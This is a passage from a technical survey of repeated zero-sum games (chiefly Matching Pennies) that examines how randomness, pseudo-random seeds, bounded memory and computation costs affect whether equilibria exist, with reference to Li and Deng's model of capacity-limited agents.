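Pretending to be weak can help a player in some cases. Suppose the players meet repeatedly, see each other's past actions and can occasionally choose new blocks. Player 2 has capacity 4 but has used only blocks of two, so player 1 concludes that player 2's capacity is 2 and switches to HHTT, which is safe against a player with that capacity. Player 2 then replies with TTHH and wins every round.

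This story requires three things that the committed-sequence game lacks: a capacity that the opponent doesn't know, actions that the opponent can see, and later rounds in which to exploit the opponent's mistake. Similar requirements appear in the literature on deception. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) treats a message as deceptive if it leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. An audience that ignores the message cannot be deceived. Deception also cannot occur in equilibrium in a game of perfect information, but it can if the sender knows something that the audience does not.

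Münster (2009), in *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information*, finds that able contestants sometimes make little effort in an early round so that their opponents will think they are weak, when the same contestants meet again and can observe each other's effort. Archibald and Shoham, in *Hustling in Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Execution*, study players who pretend to be less skilled than they are, in games where one player's true skill is not common knowledge. They also give a "hustle-proof" strategy, which maximises a player's payoff whatever the other player's true skill is.

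Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) point out in *Towards a Theory of Deception* that in zero-sum games a rational opponent can secure the value of the game whatever the player does, so standard theory gives the player no reason to build a reputation. To explain how a player could mislead an opponent about "how smart he is", they assume an opponent who knows only how others behave on average across groups of situations and therefore draws wrong conclusions from particular actions. Crawford (2003) also relies on limited reasoning in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, where in some of the main cases rational players exploit boundedly rational ones without being fooled themselves.

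The limits in Li and Deng's model might play a similar role. Player 1 in the story above is vulnerable because it must commit to a definite block. An opponent with hidden capacity could not exploit a player who was able to toss a fair coin.

Pretending to have less capacity would not explain why an equilibrium is missing, even if capacities were private and actions visible. In Münster's model, contestants hide their ability in equilibrium. Sobel notes that deception is typical of mixed-strategy equilibria in zero-sum games where one player has private information and the other observes that player's action. In these models, the players' strategies already account for possible deception, and neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

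## Randomness and opponents who observe

In the committed-sequence game, one coin toss per player is enough to restore equilibrium. Before play begins, each player tosses a fair coin and then plays the result in every round. Suppose player 2 switches to a sequence with heads in 70 per cent of rounds. Player 1 wins 70 per cent of rounds if player 1's coin landed heads and 30 per cent if it landed tails, which averages 50 per cent. The average is the same for any other frequency of heads, and the same is true if player 1 switches instead. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an exact equilibrium.

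This equilibrium requires almost no capacity, since "always heads" and "always tails" are blocks of length 1. It exists for every pair of capacities, whether or not the players may use less than they have. Li and Deng's theorem that no equilibrium exists when players may use less than their full capacity therefore depends on the rule that each player must commit to a single sequence.

Renault and colleagues use the same idea to show that every zero-sum committed-sequence game has a value in mixed strategies. A player draws one action with the probabilities that are optimal for a single round, then repeats it forever. In Forgó's penalty kick game, the kicker would choose left, right or middle once at random and send every kick that way. This secures the value of the game against a goalkeeper who has also committed in advance.

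The guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss. If both players repeat a single action forever, one wins every round. They can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide whether to play a longer block or its opposite. For example, player 1 can choose between HHTT and TTHH, and player 2 between HT and TH. Each player still shows heads with probability 1/2 in any given round, so neither can gain by switching. Each also wins exactly half the rounds, however the coins land.

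### Secret and known seeds

Li and Deng accept, in a short appendix remark, that their results would need to be adapted for agents with true randomness. But they argue that AI agents typically use pseudo-randomness, for example from a fixed seed, which "degenerates to deterministic behavior", and that the gap between the two becomes negligible in the long run.

A pseudo-random generator is a deterministic program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. As Li and Deng point out, the same seed always produces the same sequence, and a generator with finite memory eventually repeats itself. But whether an equilibrium exists depends on what the opponent knows about the seed when choosing a sequence.

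The smallest possible generator has a one-bit seed. Seed 0 produces heads forever and seed 1 produces tails forever. If player 2 knows the seed, player 2 can win every round. If someone draws the seed with a fair coin and keeps it secret, the result is again the one-coin equilibrium, and player 2 can't win more than half the rounds on average. This difference in player 2's average win rate is as large after a billion rounds as after one, even though both possible sequences are as simple as a sequence can be.

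A seed that a developer chose once and copied into every installation is closer to a known seed, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it ahead of time. If each installation gets a fresh secret seed, the agent's strategy is mixed, even though each installation is deterministic. Neyman and Okada (2005), in *Growth of Strategy Sets, Entropy, and Nonstationary Bounded Recall*, describe a similar interpretation, in which a mixed strategy is the distribution of pure strategies in a population of potential players. If half the machines in a population always play heads and half always play tails, an opponent who meets one at random is equally likely to face heads or tails, although no machine randomizes.

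The one-coin equilibrium depends on how often each move appears across the sequences the player might have been given, whereas Li and Deng's mixed strategies are frequencies of moves over time within one sequence. A population of constant sequences gives full protection, even though each sequence contains only heads or only tails.

A seed can also be partly secret. If player 2 has a 20 per cent chance of learning it, player 2 can win every round in those cases and half the rounds otherwise, which averages 60 per cent. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2019) studies how much a player can secure over a finite number of rounds in repeated zero-sum games with such leaks.

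### Random bits against an observer

An observing opponent can base each action on the other player's past actions. If that player's only randomness is a single coin flip, the opponent learns the result in the first round and can win every round after that. A longer random seed protects the player for longer, but each round can reveal some information about the seed.

Budinich and Fortnow consider *n* rounds of Matching Pennies in which each player sees the other's earlier moves and has unlimited computing power but a limited supply of fair coin tosses. When both players have the same number of tosses, a γ-equilibrium exists if and only if that number is at least *n*(1 − γ).

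The payoffs here are +1 and −1, so the possible gain on the 0-to-1 scale is γ/2. With 90 bits for 100 rounds, γ is 0.1, and each player has a strategy that wins at least 55 rounds on average against the other. The two players' wins add up to 100, so whatever strategies they use, at least one of them averages 50 wins or fewer and could gain at least 5 by switching.

The strategy that wins the 55 rounds is for an observer who knows the opponent's program but not its coin tosses. The 90 tosses have 2⁹⁰ possible outcomes, and each gives one plan of play. In each round, the observer works out the next move under every remaining plan and predicts the move that most of them give. After the round, the observer discards the plans that don't match the opponent's actual move.

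In a small example, player 2 has two random bits for three rounds, and so four equally likely plans. The table shows two ways to choose those plans, with player 1's chance of predicting correctly in each round.

| Player 2's four plans | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Player 1's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHT, HTH, THH, TTT | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| HHH, HHT, HTH, THH | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 |

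With the first set of plans, the first two rounds are fair coin tosses, but they use up both random bits, so player 1 is certain to win the third. With the second set, no round is certain in advance, but player 1 has an edge in all three and wins more on average. Player 2 can't hold player 1 below an average of two wins with any set of four plans.

To prove this in general, Budinich and Fortnow keep track of the quantity

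φ = (rounds won − rounds lost) − log₂(number of plans left),

where the wins and losses are the observer's. If the opponent has *n*(1 − γ) bits, φ starts at −*n*(1 − γ). Suppose that in some round a share *p* of the remaining plans agree with the majority. The observer's expected payoff in that round is 2*p* − 1. The expected fall in the logarithm, which is the information the observer gains, is

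−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The observer's expected winnings and the bits it learns add up to 1 both at *p* = 1/2, where it expects to win nothing but learns one bit, and at *p* = 1, where it is certain to win but learns nothing. Between these values the sum is larger. At *p* = 3/4, for example, it is 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. So φ rises by at least 1 per round on average, and after *n* rounds its expected value is at least *n* − *n*(1 − γ) = *n*γ. At least one plan is always left, so the logarithm is never negative, and the observer's wins must exceed its losses by at least *n*γ on average. For 100 rounds and 90 bits, this margin is 10, or 55 wins to 45.

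In effect, the opponent needs one random bit to make a round unpredictable, and it loses payoff in any other round. It loses least by tossing a fair coin until its bits run out. The same plan gives the equilibrium in the other half of the theorem. Both players toss coins for the first 90 of 100 rounds. In the last 10, player 1 plays heads every time and player 2 alternates, so each wins five. Either player could win all 10 of those rounds by changing its moves, a gain of 5 rounds in 100, but neither can gain anything in the first 90.

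If either player is short of random bits, no exact equilibrium exists. Suppose player 2 is just one bit short. Player 1 can then win slightly more than half the rounds on average, while player 2 can always win at least half. These shares add up to more than 100%, so in every pair of strategies at least one player could do better by switching.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extends Budinich and Fortnow's bound, which counts coin tosses, to players with biased or irregular sources of randomness. It does this by measuring entropy, the average information in a random choice. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads 68 per cent of the time has about 0.9. A player who tossed the biased coin in all 100 rounds would use about 90 bits, as many as in 90 fair tosses, but the observer could win about 68 rounds by always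 betting on heads. The player would do much better to toss a fair coin in 90 rounds and play predictably in the other 10.

In an endless game with average payoffs, a finite supply of random bits does not help against an observer with no limits, because the rounds after the bits run out determine the average. If later rounds count for less, a finite supply can be enough. For example, if payoffs are +1 and −1 and each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, winning every round forever would be worth 100. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, about 920 random bits then keep either player's possible gain below 0.01.

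### Games that need fewer bits

Hubáček and colleagues show that other repeated two-player zero-sum games have a similar requirement for randomness. If every equilibrium of a single round requires at least β random bits from a player, every equilibrium of *n* rounds requires at least *n*β.

If player 2's choice is predictable in some round that the players might reach, player 1 can exploit this in that round and play the safe mixed strategy in all later ones. Player 1 loses nothing in the later rounds, because in a zero-sum game the safe strategy earns as much as any equilibrium does. Player 1 therefore gains by deviating, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

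This argument can fail if the players' interests partly coincide. Hubáček and colleagues add two actions to Matching Pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". Two players who cooperate get 3 each. A player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, a gain of 3. A player whose opponent punishes gets at most −3. The players can cooperate in every round except the last, then toss a coin in the last round, where each has an expected payoff of 0. If one player deviates before the last round, the other punishes for the rest of the game. The deviator gains at most 3 and loses at least 3 later, so neither player benefits from deviating. Each player needs one random bit, however long the game is.

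The threat of punishment makes the coin tosses unnecessary, since players need not hide a move that the opponent does not want to exploit. Such a threat cannot work in ordinary Matching Pennies, because each player already gets only 1/2 in equilibrium, and an opponent cannot force a player who tosses coins below that.

### Observers with limited time

The majority strategy takes an enormous amount of computation. With 90 random bits, the observer has to consider about 10²⁷ plans before the first round. Budinich and Fortnow therefore turn to players limited to polynomial time, whose computation grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For these players, far fewer random bits may be enough if one-way functions exist.

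A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time method for computing *f*(*x*) from *x*. But if someone picks *x* at random and reveals only *f*(*x*), every polynomial-time method of finding an input that gives the same output has a negligible chance of success. "Negligible" means that the chance eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², and every other such power, as the input length *n* grows. (Budinich and Fortnow actually use circuits of polynomial size, which are slightly more powerful than polynomial-time programs.)

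A cryptographic pseudo-random generator stretches a truly random seed into a longer sequence that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from real coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator has this property if and only if no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit from the earlier ones with probability noticeably above 1/2. A player in Matching Pennies needs exactly this protection against prediction. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later proved that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and that the seed can then be as short as *n*^δ bits for any δ above 0.

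Budinich and Fortnow combine these results to show that, if one-way functions exist, polynomial-time players with *n*^δ random bits each can come very close to equilibrium in a game of *n* rounds, when *n* is large enough. With δ = 1/2, each player would need about 1,000 random bits instead of a million for a game of a million rounds.

To see why, suppose both players use such a generator and player 1 has a polynomial-time strategy that wins noticeably more than half the rounds. Then its chance of winning must be noticeably above 1/2 in at least one round, say round *i*. We could test whether a sequence is random by playing the strategy against it and checking whether the strategy wins round *i*. It would win exactly half the time against real coin tosses and more often against the generator. The test would therefore distinguish the generator's output from real coin tosses, which by definition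 no polynomial-time test can do.

Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, every polynomial-time generator is predictable. In any pair of strategies, at least one player wins no more than half the rounds, and that player could do better by predicting the other's moves. Hubáček and colleagues show that, without one-way functions, a polynomial-time player can exploit an opponent who is even one random bit short. They prove a similar result for zero-sum games in general, if no pure strategy is always at least as good as the others and the opponent's number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The player learns enough about the opponent's random bits from past moves to predict a later move, then plays the best reply. The proven gain is small and may shrink as the game gets longer. They leave open whether an efficient player could always gain some fixed amount per round.

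No one has proved that one-way functions exist, which Hubáček and colleagues call the major open problem of cryptography. Private-key encryption depends on the assumption that they do. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated P versus NP as unsolved in late November 2026.

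Extra computing time can also reduce the number of random bits a player needs. Suppose player 1 can run for at most *n*^*k* steps, for some fixed *k*, while player 2 may use a larger power of *n*. Under a further assumption about which problems are hard, player 2 needs only a constant multiple of log *n* random bits, while player 1 still needs *n*^δ. A seed as short as player 2's has only polynomially many possible values, but player 1 doesn't have enough time to try them all. The game therefore still has an approximate equilibrium despite the large difference in computing power.

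Ordinary pseudo-random generators don't give this protection, because they are designed to pass statistical tests, not to resist prediction. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the output of linear congruential generators. These generators multiply the last number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a third number, the modulus. For a fixed modulus as large as 2³², the networks learned to predict sequences generated with constants that were not in the training data.

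*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) did the same for permuted congruential generators, a widely used family that scrambles the numbers before releasing them. Its networks had up to 50 million parameters and could reliably predict the output even when each number was cut to a single bit. Each bit can stand for heads or tails, so such a network could beat a Matching Pennies player that used one of these generators with a secret seed.

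The number of outputs a network had to see grew as the square root of the modulus, so quadrupling the modulus about doubled the number required. The largest modulus Tao and Barkeshli tested was 2²², about four million, which is small for a generator in everyday software. But the experiments show that a seed may not stay secret for long once an opponent can watch the output.

Li and Deng's remark is about long-run payoffs, which are averages over infinitely many rounds, so in principle they depend only on what happens after a generator starts to repeat. A generator with 256 bits of memory must repeat itself after at most 2²⁵⁶ rounds, and an observer with enough memory could win every round after that. But at a billion rounds per second, it could take more than 10⁶⁰ years for the generator to repeat. For an agent in use, the long run matters less than whether an opponent can predict the generator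 in the time available.

### Observers with limited memory

Ben-Porath limits the observer's memory instead of its computing time. Each player chooses a finite automaton at random before play begins, and the two automata then respond to each other's moves forever. An equilibrium always exists, so Ben-Porath asks how much larger one player's automaton must be before the extra size helps.

An observer with enough states can win almost every round. In Matching Pennies there are 2ⁿ × *n*²ⁿ automata with *n* states and a fixed starting state. Ben-Porath builds a single machine that beats all of them, using *n* times as many states as there are automata. That is 128 states for *n* = 2, where there are 64 automata, and about 10²⁴ states for *n* = 10.

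The machine starts by playing the winning reply to one candidate opponent. When the actual opponent makes a move that this candidate would not make, the machine switches to the winning reply to another candidate that fits all the moves so far. Each unexpected move rules out at least one candidate, so after finitely many mistakes the machine wins every round. Like the majority strategy, it works by elimination, and in the long run the opponent gains nothing by choosing its machine at random.

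Ben-Porath's main result is that an observer gains nothing in the limit unless its size grows at least exponentially with the other player's. Let *Q*(*n*) be the number of states the observer has when the other player has *n*. If ln *Q*(*n*)/*n* tends to 0 as *n* grows, the value of the game tends to the value of a single round, which is 1/2 in Matching Pennies. This covers every observer whose size is a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*¹⁰.

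For the proof, let player 1 toss a fair coin *n* times before play begins, then repeat the resulting block forever. This takes *n* states and *n* random bits. On the first pass through the block, player 2 cannot predict the next toss and wins about half the rounds. The second pass is harder to analyse, because player 2 has now seen the whole block and its machine may have stored useful information about it.

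Whatever the machine has stored, though, it must start the second repetition in one of its *Q* states. If that state were chosen before player 1 tossed the coins, each of the machine's moves would depend only on tosses it had already seen, so its chance of winning any given round would be exactly 1/2. By a standard bound on coin tosses, its chance of winning more than a share 1/2 + ε of the *n* rounds would then be at most e^(−2ε²*n*).

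Call a block "bad" if there is any starting state from which the machine would win more than that share. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance of a bad block is at most

*Q* × e^(−2ε²*n*).

If ln *Q* is small compared with *n*, this tends to 0. For every other block, the machine can't win more than a share 1/2 + ε in any repetition, whatever its memory holds, because every state it could be in is already covered.

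Suppose player 1 has 1,000 states and player 2 has a million. With ε = 0.1, the chance of a bad block is at most about 0.2 per cent, so player 2 can win at most a little over 60 per cent of rounds on average. If player 1 has 10,000 states, the same calculation with ε = 0.04 lowers the limit to about 54 per cent. Player 1 tosses the coins only once, before an endless game begins. Any fixed number of tosses would be useless in such a game against Budinich and Fortnow's unlimited observer.

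An exponentially larger machine may need little memory on a real computer. A device with *b* bits of memory can be in 2^*b* states, so a number of bits proportional to *n* is enough for exponentially many states. A block of 1,000 coin tosses fits in 125 bytes, and any opponent that can store it can win every round after the first repetition. In practice, Ben-Porath's theorem therefore protects player 1 only if the block is much longer than the opponent can remember. Player 1 could use a cryptographic generator with a secret seed to produce a very long block without storing it. An opponent who remembered every move so far would still have to predict the next one.

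Neyman and Okada consider a player whose memory grows over time and who plays forever against an observer with no limits. At round *t*, the player remembers only the most recent moves. The player can still secure the value of the game if the number of remembered rounds grows at least as fast as a certain multiple of log *t*, which is a share of the past that shrinks toward zero. If the number stays below some smaller multiple of log *t*, the player can secure only what a pure strategy would, which is nothing in Matching Pennies.

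The lower limit on the player's randomness comes from counting strategies. If the player has only finitely many, as with automata of a fixed size, the observer eventually learns enough to predict every move. To stay safe in Matching Pennies, the number of strategies that the observer could tell apart after *t* rounds must grow about as fast as 2^*t*. This amounts to one random bit per round, as in Budinich and Fortnow's theorem, although the player may draw all the bits before the game starts.

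### Limited computation or missing randomness?

Earlier results by Ehud Kalai and William Stanford assume that players can't choose their automata at random. Ben-Porath sets these results aside for zero-sum games because "in zero-sum games there is typically no equilibrium if players cannot randomize". Li and Deng's players face the same restriction and also have limited capacity.

The two possible causes in the committed-sequence game are the capacity limit and the lack of randomness, and we can separate them by removing one at a time. We first remove the capacity limit, so both players can choose any infinite sequence, still without randomness. Renault and colleagues show that this game generally has no value. In Matching Pennies, one of the players can always gain at least 1/2, for the same reason as with equal required periods. We then restore the capacity limit and allow each player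 one coin toss. The table gives the four combinations when players may use less than their full capacity.

| | No randomness | One coin toss each |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited capacity | no equilibrium; someone can gain at least 1/2 | exact equilibrium |
| Limited capacity | no equilibrium; someone can gain at least 1/3 | exact equilibrium |

There is no equilibrium because the players lack randomness. A deterministic program can't produce a secret random choice on its own, however much memory it has, so a faster or larger computer would not solve the problem. The capacity limit doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists. If anything, it makes the failure slightly milder, because the player with the smaller capacity can't always match the other's sequence.

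Limits on computation can substitute for randomness, as they do with coprime required periods and in Hu's equilibria. An observer's limits can reduce the number of random bits the other player needs. The player needs one fresh random bit per round against an observer with unlimited computing power, but may need only a much shorter seed against a polynomial-time observer. If the observer has a small memory, the player can repeat a single random block forever.

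None of these models penalises agents for randomising. Halpern and Pass, whose work Hubáček and colleagues discuss, found that equilibrium may fail again if agents are penalised for it.

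## Reasons to compute less

The payoffs in Li and Deng's model don't account for the resources an agent uses, although Li and Deng mention agents "conserving resources". An agent's only reason to shorten its block is therefore to line it up with the opponent's. In practice, an agent may compute less to save money or time, to make a threat believable, or to hide what it can do.

### When computing has a price

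*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) starts with a one-player game. The player sees a large odd number and must either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer pays $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining pays $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If finding the answer costs more than $1, the player does better by declining.

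In *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai give each strategy a penalty and subtract it from the player's payoff. The penalty for a mixed strategy is the average of the penalties for the strategies in it, weighted by their probabilities, so randomising itself adds no penalty.

In the main example, two players prepare for a computer chess match with a prize of $100,000. Each buys either program A for $10,000 or program B for $50,000. The table gives White's chance of winning.

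| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55% | 13% |
| White buys B | 93% | 51% |

Program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points whichever program Black buys. That is worth $38,000, but B costs $40,000 more than A, so White buys A. B raises Black's chance by 42 points, which is worth $42,000, so Black buys B. Black then wins 87 per cent of the time, although White has the advantage when both use the same program. Neither player can gain by switching programs.

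Once players pay for their strategies, a zero-sum game is no longer zero-sum, because money leaves the game. Ben-Sasson and colleagues get around this by imagining a zero-sum game in which each player pays that cost to the other. Neither player can affect what the other pays, so each player's gain from switching strategies is the same in both games. The two games therefore have the same best replies and equilibria, and von Neumann's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium.

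Suppose that in Matching Pennies player 1 must pay 0.2 to play heads, and everything else is free. In equilibrium, this charge changes only player 2's behaviour. Player 1 still plays heads half the time, but player 2 now plays heads 60 per cent of the time. Player 1 nets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from heads and 0.4 from tails, so has no reason to switch.

Player 2's guarantee also takes a different form, because it depends on the cost of player 1's strategy. Player 2 wins 40 per cent of the time if player 1 plays heads and 60 per cent if player 1 plays tails, so player 2 can be sure of 0.6 minus that cost. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that optimal strategies have this property in every two-player zero-sum game with strategy costs.

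Average play still approaches equilibrium with these costs if both players use fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player keeps choosing a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. This is because the best replies are the same as in the imaginary zero-sum game. The proof requires that the cost of a strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so it would not cover players who rent computers by the hour if a stronger opponent makes their programs run longer.

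Suppose that in the committed-sequence game, each action in a player's block slightly reduces that player's payoff. If players can toss a coin before play begins, the one-coin equilibrium survives, with both players using the shortest possible block. A player facing a coin-tosser wins half the rounds on average, so a longer block would lower their payoff without winning them more rounds.

If players can't randomise, at least one player can still gain at least 1/3 by deviating, even with the charge, because neither of the deviations in Li and Deng's proof needs a longer block than the one it replaces.

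Players may also face a cost for changing strategy. Halpern and Pass note that any ε-equilibrium becomes an exact equilibrium if switching costs more than ε. With capacities of 3 and 2, the players can hold sequences from which neither can gain more than 1/3 by switching, so a switching cost above 1/3 would keep both in place. The weakness of this explanation is that a high enough switching cost would justify any strategy. Halpern and Pass accept this, but reply that people do keep strategies they know to be poor because changing them takes effort.

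Penalties for computation can also make cooperation stable. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, standard theory predicts that both players always defect. Halpern and Pass reduce a player's payoff for using memory. The best reply to "tit for tat" is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds. If later rounds count for somewhat less and the game is long enough, the extra payoff from defecting in the last round is smaller than even a modest penalty for memory. Both players then do best to play tit for tat, and they cooperate throughout.

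### When randomising has a price

In the models above, randomising does not reduce a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass also consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which it does. A player's payoff falls by 1 if their program always makes the same move and by 2 if it randomises.

This game has no equilibrium. Against any strategy of the opponent, at least one of the three moves earns at least as much on average as the player's mixture. A player who randomises can therefore do better by switching to that move and saving the charge, so neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. But two players who don't randomise are not in equilibrium either, because at least one of them could switch to a winning move.

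The same argument applies to Matching Pennies, however small the charge for randomising. But a small charge still leaves a near-equilibrium. If both players toss a fair coin, either can gain only the charge by switching to a fixed move, so with a charge of 0.01 the fair-coin pair is a 0.01-equilibrium. Li and Deng's players can't randomise at all, and at least one of them can always gain 1/3 or more by switching strategy.

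*On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2018) describes a game that gives players a stronger reason to compute less by rewarding them for the time they save. Each player has a program that may run for at most *T* steps. The programs first play Matching Pennies, then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can. The program that prints more earns a bonus of 1, which comes from the other player because the game is meant to be zero-sum.

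Suppose *T* is 10. A program that always plays heads needs one step to do so and can print nine characters. A program that tosses a coin first needs at least one more step and can print at most eight. A player who randomises can therefore switch to a fixed move that does no worse in Matching Pennies and print more characters. That player then ties for the bonus instead of losing it, or wins it instead of tying. If neither player randomises, the loser of Matching Pennies can win by playing the other side of the coin. In every case, some player can gain at least 1, so the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

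Limiting the players to a finite list of programs would not restore equilibrium. In an ordinary game, a mixture of best replies is itself a best reply. Here, choosing between two programs at random uses a step, so the mixture can be worse than either program alone.

The effort of predicting an opponent can also make an equilibrium possible. Halpern and Pass describe a tennis server who chooses left or right and a receiver who may guess which. If the receiver guesses correctly, the receiver gains 1 point and the server loses 1. A wrong guess does the reverse, and both get 0 if the receiver doesn't guess. Suppose the server uses a pseudo-random generator that the receiver could predict at most 50.1 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 serves, guessing would earn the receiver at most about 2 points. If the effort of predicting outweighs that gain, the receiver does best not to try, and the players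 are in equilibrium even though the server's choices are not truly random.

### When an equilibrium exists

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players can choose at random from a finite list of deterministic programs without a penalty for randomizing, and if a computer can calculate the game's payoffs and probabilities. They treat each program as one strategy in an ordinary game, subtract the penalty for its computation from the payoff, and apply Nash's theorem.

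A machine must be able to play the equilibrium, whose probabilities may be irrational numbers. Halpern and Pass show that some equilibrium has probabilities that a computer can calculate to any precision. The machine then tosses coins to generate a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, until the digits determine which program to run.

This procedure ends with probability 1, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough. Even rock-paper-scissors has this problem. After *T* tosses of a fair coin, the probability of any result is a whole number divided by 2^*T*, so it cannot be exactly 1/3. If only steps after the first 10,000 reduce a player's payoff, rock-paper-scissors has no exact equilibrium, though players can come extremely close to one. Matching Pennies does not have this problem because one toss produces a probability of exactly 1/2.

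In an earlier summary of their work, Halpern and Pass state the condition in terms of the penalty for computation. A randomised strategy's penalty must equal the average of the penalties for the strategies it mixes. Ben-Sasson and colleagues assume the same. This seems reasonable for an agent that can generate random bits with little computation. It also holds if each agent runs one definite program without randomising and the probabilities describe what other players believe about that agent, an interpretation that Halpern and Pass take from Robert Aumann.

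Free randomness does not guarantee an equilibrium if players can always use more computing time. In Halpern, Pass and Reichman's other construction, two players compete to solve the most puzzles. In game number *n*, both receive the same set of about log₂ *n* puzzles. Each puzzle gives the output of a one-way function, and the player must find an input that produces it. The inputs get longer from one puzzle to the next.

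If *n* is about a million, there are 20 puzzles, with inputs of 20 bits, 40 bits, 60 bits and so on. Trying every input takes about a million attempts for the first puzzle, and each later puzzle takes about a million times as many as the one before. Puzzle *i* therefore takes about *n*^*i* attempts, which is a polynomial in *n* for any fixed *i*.

Both players must use polynomial-time programs, but they may choose any polynomial. Suppose both programs run for at most *n*² steps. If the one-way function is hard enough, neither is likely to solve more than 120 puzzles once *n* is large. But a program that runs for about *n*¹²² steps, which is still polynomial, can solve 121 by trying every input. Whatever programs the players use, one of them can do better by switching to a slower one, and the possible gain doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

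This is a version of Wald's larger-number game in which each player in effect names an exponent. Neither game has a best choice, so randomising doesn't help. Halpern and colleagues compare the code-breaking race to Bitcoin, where miners compete to solve cryptographic puzzles and keep buying more sophisticated machines. Their comparison leaves out the cost of the machines, which would eventually make the next one not worth buying.

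The race has an obvious equilibrium if players have no time limit, because both can solve every puzzle. *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2019) proves more generally that an ε-equilibrium always exists in such sequences of games if players may use any Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each game in the sequence is finite, so a machine with enough time can search for an approximate equilibrium and then play it.

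These results depend on the two conditions of Nash's theorem, that players have finitely many strategies and can randomize among them. The table shows which condition fails in each game.

| Game | Finite list of options | Free random choice | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum games with strategy costs | yes | yes | exists |
| Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising | yes | no | none |
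| Matching Pennies with a bonus for unused time | yes | no | none |
| Code-breaking race in polynomial time | no | yes | none |
| Committed sequences, shorter blocks allowed | yes | no | none |

Ben-Sasson and colleagues' result therefore differs from the failures in rock-paper-scissors and Matching Pennies because it assumes that randomising carries no extra penalty. These games still have an equilibrium when computation is penalised, unless the penalty applies to randomising itself.

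### Simplicity as a threat

A player can also benefit from being unable to compute more. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet study repeated games between a finite automaton and an opponent with no computational limits. They require the automaton to be connected, meaning it can get from any state to any other, so that it can't punish the opponent forever for one early move. The unlimited player then has a strategy that is best against every such automaton. They show that the weaker player can sometimes use this to "blackmail" the stronger one.

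For example, suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The weaker player uses a five-state automaton that alternates between defecting and cooperating as long as the opponent keeps cooperating. If the opponent defects, the automaton defects for the next three rounds and then starts again.

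An opponent who always cooperates alternates between payoffs of 0 and 3, averaging 1.5, while the automaton averages 3.5. Defecting whenever the automaton cooperates gives the opponent payoffs of 0, 4, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.4, and always defecting averages 1. The opponent's best reply is therefore to always cooperate, even though both players could have had 3 from mutual cooperation.

The threat works because the automaton can't change its strategy. If the weaker player could revise its strategy during the game, the opponent might refuse to cooperate and wait for a better offer. An agent with plenty of capacity might therefore benefit from letting a very simple program play for it, provided the opponent can tell that the program will not change. This would give the agent a reason to leave capacity unused, and the resulting play could be stable.

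There is no such profit in Matching Pennies. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, attribute the difference to whether the automaton can reward or punish its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma, which has the payoffs used above, the opponent can get 4 if the automaton cooperates but at most 1 if it defects. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who predicts the automaton's next action gets 1 whether that action is heads or tails, so the automaton has no reward to withhold.

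The same difference affects how quickly an opponent can learn to play well. Fortnow and Whang describe a prisoner's dilemma automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent plays one particular sequence of moves, then starts to cooperate. An automaton with 21 states can use any of about a million sequences of 20 moves. The opponent can find the right one only by trying them, so the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

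In Matching Pennies, a polynomial-time program can learn to beat any deterministic finite automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's size. The program builds a partial model of the automaton and uses it to predict the next action. Each lost round reveals an error in the model and helps to correct it. The program can stop exploring once it finds a cycle of moves that wins every round, so it doesn't have to learn the whole automaton. This is consistent with Ben-Porath's result that an observer needs exponentially many states, because that result counts states, not bits of memory.

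Matching Pennies and the prisoner's dilemma also differ when opponents are much more powerful than automata. Fortnow and Whang prove that in Matching Pennies a single computable strategy is best against every polynomial-time strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they construct a polynomial-time strategy that has a best reply, but no computable strategy does nearly as well as that reply.

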